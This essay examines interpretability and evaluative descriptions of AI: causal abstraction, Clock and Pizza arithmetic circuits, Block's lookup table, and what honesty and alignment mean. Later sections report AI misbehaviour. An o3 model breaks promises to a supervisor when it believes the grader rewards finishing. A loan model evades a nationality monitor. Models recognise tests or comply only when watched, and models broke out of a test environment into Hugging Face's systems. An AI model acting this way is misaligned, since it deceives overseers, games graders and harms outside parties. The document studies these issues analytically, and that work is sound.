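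A better remedy is to require that an alignment work in cases researchers did not use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation using one set of names and tested it on others, its score was low. A translation that had captured how the model handles names in general should have scored well on the new names too. This requirement doesn't depend on guessing how networks store information. It also fits the purpose of explaining a network, which is usually to predict what it will do next. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found inside a model helped predict its answers to altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

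Generalisation has limits as a test, too. The result depends on which new cases researchers choose, since an alignment that holds for new names may fail for new sentence structures. Very small tasks also leave little to generalise to. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong account has few ways to fail. This may help explain why so many accounts passed, and why additional tasks reduced the number.

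Others would accept that a network has many explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that if the aim is to predict and control a network, an explanation that does this need not be the only one. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard are similarly willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a strange translation, but they deny that every such claim explains much.

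This is reasonable for descriptions that differ only in grain, such as the circuit with B₂ and the circuit without it. It is less satisfactory when two accounts have passed the same tests but disagree about an intervention nobody has tried. At most one of them is right about that intervention, and accepting both would mean leaving open a question that an experiment could answer. Choosing the simpler account does not settle the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments a preference for the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

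### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Because it is so hard to establish which algorithm a network uses, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests only whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Their method starts by altering parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task. This produces variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. They then measure how closely the activations of different networks correspond under linear translation. If networks 1 and 2 share an interpretation, network 1 should be no closer to its own variants than to network 2. Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. If *s* is the number of times in *n* rounds that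 a network was at least as close to its own variant, then the score, called *congruity*, is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

Ten rounds contain twenty comparisons. The score is 1 if the network is closer to its own variant in ten of them, 0.5 if it is closer in fifteen, and 0 if it is closer in all twenty.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and then checked it, and two counted numbers to detect duplicates. They built a network for each algorithm and made 100 variants of each network, all with at least 96% accuracy. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that used the counting algorithms.

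They then applied the method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana and the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to complete such sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models of very different sizes scored as equivalent, which suggests that researchers could study a small model to learn how a larger one performs the task.

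The method still has some of the earlier difficulties. It measures similarity using linear translations, so it depends on the same assumption about how networks store information. Researchers also need to know which parts of a language model matter before they can make the variants. But the intermediate score for the sorting algorithms is useful. Two networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail ("sort, then check") and differ at a finer one (how they sort), so whether they work the same way may have a yes or no answer only at a stated level of detail.

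### Distinct in content, but open to testing inside

Causal abstraction can also apply to descriptions in terms of goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond discuss *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ratings, so neither part aims at the reward. Yet the system as a whole seems to pursue the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this description is right because a causal model with a single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the model with two parts.

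They too have to exclude trivial cases. Anything counts as a rational agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally well, so they require that an agent's behaviour change in some circumstances.

"The system pursues the reward" therefore attributes a goal that neither the actor nor the critic has, so it is more than a shorter list of facts about them. Similarly, "the first pair matches" does not mention neurons, and it could be part of a true account of a child or a chimpanzee doing the same task. Defenders of higher-level explanation are right that it has its own content, but whether such an explanation is true still depends partly on the internals. If moving H₁ and H₂ from one run to another had left the network's answer unchanged where the circuit implies a change, the claim that the network compares two results would have been wrong, however many correct answers the network gave.

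## How far behaviour reveals the mechanism

A network can give every right answer without taking the steps someone attributes to it. Its behaviour may still be good evidence about those steps, because many other mechanisms would have behaved differently or been impossible to build.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's machine, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, is the standard example of behaviour that misleads about its source. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used it to attack the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The machine works like this:

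1. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are only finitely many.
2. They keep the ones in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. When someone types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.
4. When the person answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

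This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view known as *psychologism*. Similarly, someone could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. No one who knew the method would take the moves as a sign of skill.

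Psychologism allows intelligent beings to work in different ways. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument requires only that some mechanisms, such as the table, would show that a system is not intelligent despite its behaviour.

### What a limit on size rules out

Nobody could build Block's table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table that stores a reply to every 20-token input needs 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10¹⁴ entries.

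Most possible inputs are gibberish, but a lookup table covering only sensible conversations would still be too large to store. Block considers an objection that assumes only 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense. Even then, a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 200 gigabytes. If it replies sensibly to a huge range of new messages, it must use the same weights to handle many of them. Its behaviour and size together show that it does not rely on such a table.

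Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes the argument, because a limit on how a system arrives at its replies is a condition on its internals. He adds that the lookup table only has to be logically possible, since the dispute is about what intelligence *is*. Both points defend psychologism well, but even if we accept them, sensible replies from a system people can actually build are strong evidence that it isn't a lookup table.

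Good answers in a long conversation are stronger evidence against a stored table of replies than for any particular alternative. Block describes a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the chatbot might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block suggests the hybrid might do as well as most people in a test. Block also imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would need no table, and a longer conversation would only require more of the same calculation.

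When a task is small, a network's size is little evidence against its having memorised a table of answers. A complete table for addition modulo 59 has 3,481 entries, and a network that stores 128 values for each of the 59 numbers has 7,552 weights for those values alone. Better evidence against a table is that trained networks also get pairs right that were missing from their training data, since a table filled in during training would have no entries for them. These networks have probably learned some general procedure, but their right answers do not show which one.

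### How the Clock and the Pizza work

The Clock and the Pizza, the two procedures that Zhong and colleagues described, both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To add 10 and 3, the Clock adds their angles to get 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, so to add two angles it has to multiply coordinates, as in the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

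The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions and doubles its angle. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies towards 6.5, and the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies towards 12.5. Doubling gives 13 and 25, both of which are 1 o'clock. A network can approximate this using absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs. A network with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

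Each procedure gives every possible answer *c* a score, and the network chooses the highest. If *a* and *b* are the two inputs and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of the circle. This distance shrinks as the two inputs get further apart.

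| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Clock's score for the next number up | Pizza's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures get 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 right, but the Pizza cannot do 10 + 4. Those numbers are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair far apart on one circle can be closer together on another.

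### How the researchers told them apart

Attention lets a network multiply information from one input by information from the other, which the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Both had perfect accuracy, but they differed on three tests:

- **Distance between the inputs.** The researchers measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs the same distance apart, and divided this by how much it varied among all pairs. A result near 0 means that distance almost settles the score. The network with fixed attention got 0.17, as the Pizza predicts, and the other got 0.85.
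- **Effect of each input.** If a network averages two positions, a small shift in either one changes the scores in the same way. If it multiplies them, the effects generally differ. On a measure of how well the two effects agreed, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the other 33%.
- **One circle at a time.** When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances. With three circles it got 91.4%. The other network's accuracy did not depend on distance, and with three circles it got every sum right.

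The researchers then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like results. Other results were also possible, since only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles.

Only the distance test relies on outputs alone, and it needs the scores as well as the final answers.

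### Why the distinction is in doubt

McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network follow an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each group of neurons narrows down the answer differently, and together the groups single out one number. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in how they carry out one step of this shared strategy.

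Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found the Pizza's disc in a supposed Clock network too, make a stronger objection. They trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In both designs, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal, so the distance between the inputs mattered in the supposed Clocks too. If they are right, the results of 0.17 and 0.85 reflect a real difference in outputs, but it may be a difference of degree within a single mechanism.

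Other researchers still use the distinction. Sager and colleagues measured between 0.976 and 0.990 on the distance test in their own networks, well within the Clock's range. They also generated artificial scores, and found that Clock-style formulas explained 81% of the variation in Pizza scores and that Pizza-style formulas explained the same share in Clock scores. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the other. In Sager and colleagues' own networks, adding Pizza terms to the Clock terms explained almost no additional variation.

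The distance test separates the Clock from the Pizza well, as Zhong and colleagues defined them, but it cannot show that a network uses either one. Large models can also use surprising mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, answers questions about hours, months and weekdays by ordinary addition in base 10. One neuron responded to both 06:00 and 16:00, whose hours end in the same digit but are at different places on a clock face. Someone who knew only that the model could work out what time is four hours after 18:00 might well have guessed that it used a circle.

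### Behavioural signatures

Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behavioural "signatures", patterns that one mechanism would produce and its rivals would not. Right answers on ordinary cases seldom qualify, because every plausible mechanism would produce them. A pupil who never carries will still get 21 + 34 right. Errors are often more informative because a sum has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. If a pupil is wrong on exactly the sums that require carrying, and always by 10, carelessness is a poor explanation.

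The strength of a signature depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. If 80% of systems with mechanism A show some pattern and 10% of systems with mechanism B do, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds of A over B by eight. If both figures are 80%, seeing the pattern doesn't change the odds. For example, Ku and colleagues report that when researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 how likely an event was, its answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's do. Almost any noisy process would show this pattern, because answers close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 and people estimate probabilities in a similar way.

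A signature can also have more than one explanation. Holtzman and Tan mention that a model could decode messages in an alphabet-shifting cipher but had trouble encoding them. A system that applied a simple shifting rule should do both about equally well. The model may have had no such rule, or it may have had one but also favoured probable text, which would make decoding easier because a decoded message is ordinary English and an encoded one is a jumble of letters. GPT-4 had difficulty decoding improbable messages, which suggests that this preference is at least part of the explanation.

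A mechanism with several backups can also give perfect answers even when its parts fail in a characteristic way. The network with fixed attention had a clear weakness on each circle, but the other circles compensated for it, so the final answers were perfect. The weakness was obvious only after the researchers removed the other circles.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Some hypotheses predict the same behaviour until a model's beliefs change. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically.

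To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. The first copy's documents implied that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones, while the second copy's implied the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

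The test works only if the two preferences conflict. In an early experiment without such a conflict, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, and it inferred that the leadership would want that style too. A change in its behaviour therefore did not show whom it was trying to please.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version, and the original model already favoured the grader. But the result also shows that the method can mislead.

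They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. When the grader disagreed with users or developers about coding style, later versions sided more with the grader. When the disagreement did not involve the grader, the results changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

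| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This result is evidence about what happens inside the model, obtained without reading its activations. In the late version, some internal state that depends on what the grader rewards strongly affects whether the model keeps its word. The experiment does not show where that state is or what form it takes. It also does not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both.

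The conclusion assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. The researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after this training, and the upward trend comes from a single run. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because the model might not have absorbed the documents or recalled them during the task.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It is no longer safe to assume that being observed does not affect language models, though that assumption is part of why Holtzman and Tan think they are easier to study than people.

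### When two systems behave the same

"These two systems behave the same" can mean at least three things, and each leaves something different open.

| What the systems share | What can still differ | How to find the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same outputs on every input tested | Outputs on other inputs, and the mechanism | Test inputs for which the proposed mechanisms predict different outputs |
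| The same outputs on every possible input | The mechanism, and how behaviour changes after damage or retraining | Change something inside both systems |
| The same outputs after matching internal changes as well | The effects of changes nobody has tried, and finer details of the mechanism | Try new changes, or compare the systems in more detail |

Better tests can reveal a difference between systems that have matched only on the inputs tested so far, and signatures help researchers choose those tests. Researchers can test the networks that add on every pair of numbers, but they can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

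If two systems match on every possible input, no test of their outputs can tell them apart. A table and a rule for addition can match like this, as can Block's machine and a person over an hour of typed conversation. For someone who only uses the system, the difference in mechanism does not affect the answers. But developers often retrain models, and retraining may cause systems that matched before, such as the table and the rule, to diverge.

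Matching under internal changes is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching behaviour alone. As with causal abstraction, the result depends on which changes researchers try and how they pair up the parts of the two systems. Systems that match can also still differ in finer detail. Two networks might respond the same way when researchers remove a whole circular representation, even if one network spreads it over many more neurons. Removing a single neuron could then make some answers wrong in one network but not in the other.

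## Whether evaluative descriptions form a level of their own

People who test models usually report what a model did or how it did it, and also say whether it is safe, honest or aligned. These words may describe the model at a further level, or people may use them to judge it by some standard after it has been described in other terms.

### Adding "ought" and "may"

List compares a purely descriptive language with one that adds "it is obligatory that" and "it is permissible that", or "ought" and "may" for short. List assumes for the sake of argument that sentences with these words can be true or false, and asks what a world must contain to make them true or false.

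Besides a descriptive world, ω, we need a *selection function*, f, which maps each world to the set of worlds permissible relative to it. "It ought to be that A" is true if A holds in all the worlds that f selects, and "it may be that A" is true if A holds in at least one of them. A world for the richer language is therefore a pair, ⟨ω, f⟩.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's language model how to return a kettle. The shop also refunds postage, but the customer doesn't ask about it. The model can mention the postage refund, leave it out or deny that it exists. It leaves the refund out. Anna and Ben both have the model's weights, a full record of its activations and the shop's instructions, and they agree on every fact about what happened. But Anna's standard permits only mentioning the refund, while Ben's also permits leaving it out. "The model ought to mention the refund" is therefore true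 by Anna's standard and false by Ben's. If "aligned" means doing only what is permissible, the model is aligned by Ben's standard but not by Anna's.

Measuring the model further would not settle this. Suppose a standard must permit at least one of the three worlds, and permits the same ones whatever the model actually does. Then there are seven possible standards, and pairing each with each descriptive world gives 3 × 7 = 21 worlds for the richer language. We can recover the descriptive world from a pair by ignoring the standard, but we can't recover the pair from the descriptive world alone, because each descriptive world belongs to seven pairs. The normative facts supervene on the descriptive ones only relative to a choice of f.

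The descriptive facts supervene on the pairs and not the reverse, so the descriptive level is the higher of the two by Kim's definition. This is an odd consequence for anyone who pictures evaluation as the top level.

A model's behaviour in use also supervenes on its internals only relative to something else, such as the prompt or the machine's permissions. But those are facts that anyone can look up and add to the description. Philosophers disagree about whether we could add the right standard in the same way:

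- Naturalists think that descriptive facts settle the normative ones. In List's terms, only one selection function is possible, so either Anna or Ben has made a mistake. The facts that exposed it might well be about customers, such as what they lose by not hearing about refunds, and not about the network.
- Non-naturalists deny that descriptive facts settle which standard is right.
- Non-cognitivists reject List's starting assumption. They think that when Anna calls the model misaligned, she expresses something like disapproval and does not state a fact, so there are no extra worlds to describe.

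The richer language is a level of description, because it can tell apart 21 possibilities instead of three. Whether it corresponds to a level of reality depends on which of these philosophers is right. It is a poor candidate for a level of explanation, at least for the model's outputs, because Anna and Ben would make the same predictions about what the model will do next. Unless "safe" stands for some particular fact about the model, "It refused to help build a bomb because it is safe" explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Standards do influence models when developers train for them, but then the explanation is that the developers held a certain standard, and this would explain the outputs equally well if the standard were a bad one.

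"Ought" and "may" differ slightly in kind from "safe". *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) separates deontic categories, such as right, wrong and "ought", from evaluative ones, such as good and bad. List's argument doesn't depend on which kind of word is used. "Safe" comes in degrees, so its standard would have to rank worlds and set a cut-off. Two people could agree on the ranking but disagree about the cut-off.

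### Which facts a term judges

Anna and Ben agreed on the facts, but people who argue about whether a model lied often disagree about them, and may also disagree about which facts matter.

| Statement | What it depends on | Whether outputs can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It gives false answers" | The answers and the truth about their subject | Yes, for the answers tested |
| "It lies" | Whether it asserts things it does not believe | Only if outputs reveal its beliefs |
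| "It deceives people" | Whether it aims to give them false beliefs | Only if outputs reveal its aims |
| "It schemes" | Whether it deceives in order to defeat safety tests or controls | Only if outputs reveal its aims |
| "It was honest with this customer" | What it said, the norms of the activity, and what the customer had reason to expect | Not alone, because some of the facts are about the customer |

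A model can say something false without lying, as when it repeats a mistake from its training data or writes a villain's lines in a story. Williams and colleagues point out that we could define deception more loosely, so that a model deceives whenever it keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand. We could tell from a model's behaviour whether it meets that definition, but researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internals need a definition that refers to internal states.

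People can also be dishonest without saying anything false. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) repeat an example in which John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. The same act can be honest by one set of norms and dishonest by another. A bluff in poker is dishonest as an assertion but not as a move in the game, since the rules allow it. An act can also be honest towards one person and dishonest towards another. In their example, Bella is always 15 minutes late, so Moritz tells her and Kin to meet at 16.15 when he means 16.30. Kin knows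 about the trick and Bella does not, so the sentence is honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella. A complete description of Moritz's brain would not settle whether the sentence was honest, because that also depends on who is listening.

This account also helps identify where Anna and Ben disagree. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no well-defined social role, so it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. Leaving out the refund looks dishonest if the shop's model is like a personal adviser, but perhaps not if it is like a salesperson. They also doubt that honesty applies at all to systems that it would be inappropriate to treat as persons, because we rely on such systems without trusting them in the full sense.

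An act can be dishonest without being wrong. Lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, for example, is dishonest but justified. Much of the meaning of "dishonest" is therefore descriptive, and two people can agree that an act was dishonest while disagreeing about what the speaker should have done.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Researchers want a detector that can identify from a model's activations when the model is deceiving someone. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers did not have enough of these examples. They focused on *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

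One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player who bluffs is counting on what an opponent will believe. A dog may whine at the door to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or just because whining has got it into the garden before. We could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical.

The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is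 more likely but say only further investigation could settle the question.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that writes a false statement for a character may not be deceiving anyone, just as a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, where there has been an incident that nobody else knows about. The president then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but wrote its answer like a scene from a thriller, with its posture "ramrod straight". When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, AI safety researchers were among its most common guesses.

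Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. If Gemini then says "I am Qwen", it is lying only if it still believes that it is Gemini. After the secret-agent kind of prompt, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it give its real identity. They found it very difficult to get the same result after the Qwen instruction. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself, and that "I am Qwen" was better described as an honest mistake.

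Some apparent deception turns out, on closer inspection, not to be deception. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and added that the right answer would help to make a biological weapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, gave a wrong answer, which looked deceptive, but it often went on to explain that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a detector tested only on such cases may be responding to talk of deception, and researchers would not know whether it also works when the model doesn't state its intention. Examples are easier to collect if the detector targets statements the model knows are false, rather than deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

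None of these difficulties is about values. Everyone in a laboratory might agree that strategic deception is bad and still not know whether a particular transcript contains any.

### Two views of what counts as deception

Smith and colleagues take Dennett's side in the dispute over what beliefs are. For an interpretationist like Dennett, a model deceives someone if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it wants that person to believe something false. Whether the model counts as deceptive depends on what it would do in other circumstances, such as whether it would still make the false claim if the listener already knew the truth. A representationalist also requires a state inside the model that represents the listener as having the false belief and functions as a goal.

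The interpretationist can in principle label examples from behaviour alone, but language models make this hard. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. With animals we can usually guess the desires, since most animals want food, safety and mates. With a language model we may be unsure of both its desires and its beliefs, and its beliefs can shift with the prompt. We can also check what people say against what they do, which is harder with a model that only converses. Agents that use tools provide more evidence of this kind, because they act as well as talk.

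The representationalist has to show that some internal state is a belief. Early studies trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and some described the result as the model's belief. Williams and colleagues recount that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann challenged this description. The classifiers worked poorly on new kinds of statement, and the two philosophers argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to decide what to do. Later researchers built better datasets and intervened on the states to see whether outputs changed accordingly.

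The two views can disagree about a fully described system. Smith and colleagues suggest that deception could be like the habits of Dennett's chess program, a reliable pattern with no single internal cause. If so, an interpretationist could still call the model deceptive and a representationalist would not, even if they agreed about its outputs, its activations and how bad deception is. They would disagree only about which facts must hold for a model to count as deceptive. The choice between the views matters to anyone relying on a detector, because a detector that looks for a shared internal sign of deception would then have nothing to detect.

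### What alignment is a property of

"Aligned" is even harder, because people apply it to different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation, so we have to say what is aligned and with what. They find three ideals of alignment in the research literature.

| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what |
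|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | The system as people actually use it | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable system is optimising for | Goals that do not involve taking control |

These ideals can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, which would be dangerous if the model had hidden goals.

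*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) defines alignment behaviourally, as a property of how a system chooses actions under uncertainty, and not of its internals or training objective. Evaluators simulate many runs and estimate how often the system's choices lead to bad outcomes, including rare and severe ones. On this definition, two systems with the same distribution of choices and outcomes are equally aligned, even if their internals differ.

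Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, holds that this leaves out what matters most, drawing on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one. Both might hand in a lost wallet, but the virtuous person has no wish to keep it, while the continent one badly wants to and resists. Because their dispositions differ, we might expect them to act differently under greater temptation. Similarly, a model may refuse a harmful request because it represents the harm, because the request resembles a test, or because it is hiding its aims until later. Its outputs in a limited set of tests do not show which reason applies.

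Zare proposes testing for the disposition by pushing a model's activations away from their usual state, holding them there for a while, then releasing them to see whether the model returns to responding appropriately. Researchers would also need a comparison system that behaves the same in ordinary tests but for a different reason, such as a prompt instead of training. If both recovered in the same way, the experiment would not distinguish them.

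Zare acknowledges that recovery is not evidence of virtue, since a vicious disposition can be just as stable. Zare introduces a set V(c) of appropriate internal states for each context c, and says that nobody can read this set off the activations. It has to come from a judgement about what responding well would be. V selects among internal states as List's selection function selects among worlds. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't remove the need for a standard, and Anna and Ben could disagree about V(c) as easily as they did about refunds.

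Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, agree that outputs underdetermine dispositions but reject the demand for good dispositions. They argue first that no one could check whether a model trained by reinforcement learning complies for the right reasons. One email agent might never forward private messages, and another might never do so while someone is reviewing its traffic. If the two behave identically in every episode that affects training, training gives them the same score and changes their weights in the same way. Disguising some of those episodes as unmonitored does not help for long, because the disguised episodes also affect training, and the agent can learn to recognise whatever marks them.

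Researchers might look at a model's internals instead, but Baum and colleagues think this has limits. A classifier trained on labels based on observed behaviour has the same problem as judging from behaviour directly. Labels are reliable for models that researchers deliberately made deceptive, but a model that became deceptive on its own might have different internals.

The formal part of this argument is sound, but it does not show that training produces agents that comply only when watched. Baum and colleagues say that this depends on the biases of the training process, which remain unsettled. The argument is also more about whether tests can give certainty than whether they can give evidence. An agent can react only to its own estimate of whether anyone is watching, so a test that it mistakes for ordinary use can still expose it. Højmark and colleagues learned something about models' aims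 by changing what the models believed about their grader.

Baum and colleagues also think that good dispositions would be the wrong goal even if we could verify them. When we trust a person's character, we let them weigh reasons, make exceptions and answer for their decisions afterwards. People have a claim to this treatment that AI systems lack by default. For clear prohibitions, Baum and colleagues would rather make violations impossible. An email agent with no means of sending messages outside the company can't leak them, whatever its motives.

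Removing a model's ability to violate a norm works well for private messages but badly for honesty. Almost any sentence can mislead someone, so developers cannot remove a model's ability to mislead without stopping it from talking. Baum and colleagues concede that some norms, including those against manipulation and misleading framing, need case-by-case interpretation and may require something like a disposition. Zare's question about what lies behind the outputs still applies to those norms.

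Much of Zare's disagreement with Baum and colleagues is evaluative. They could agree about everything in a network and how it got there, and still disagree about whether we should want an artificial system to have a character.

### Fixing the standard in advance

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against judging alignment by outcomes. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, this would have been fine. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, a standard based on outcomes would make the system misaligned in retrospect. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known when they acted. Intentions are especially easy to rewrite afterwards, because people can describe almost any harm as something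 they never intended.

Großmann proposes fixing the target before looking at the results, which in List's terms means choosing f first. "The model is aligned" then becomes "the model meets this standard", a descriptive claim that can turn out false. Anna and Ben can agree that the shop's model meets Ben's standard and fails Anna's. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR called this a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope". The limit was in place before the attack, so the judgement did not depend on how much damage followed.

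Großmann argues that human values do not provide a single target, because people disagree, it is hard to learn what they want, and their values change, partly through using AI. So even when a system can be tested against a fixed standard, people can dispute whether that standard is the right one without disputing the test results.

### Two separate distinctions

A standard can apply to a system's outputs or to its internals. Zare's V(c) applies to internal states, while the tests in *Admissibility Alignment* apply to choices and their outcomes. Evaluative descriptions, like non-evaluative ones, can therefore be either behavioural or mechanistic.

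| | About behaviour | About mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "It left out the refund in 40 of 100 conversations" | "This circuit stops it from mentioning refunds" |
| Evaluative | "It ought to have mentioned the refund" | "The developers ought to remove this circuit" |

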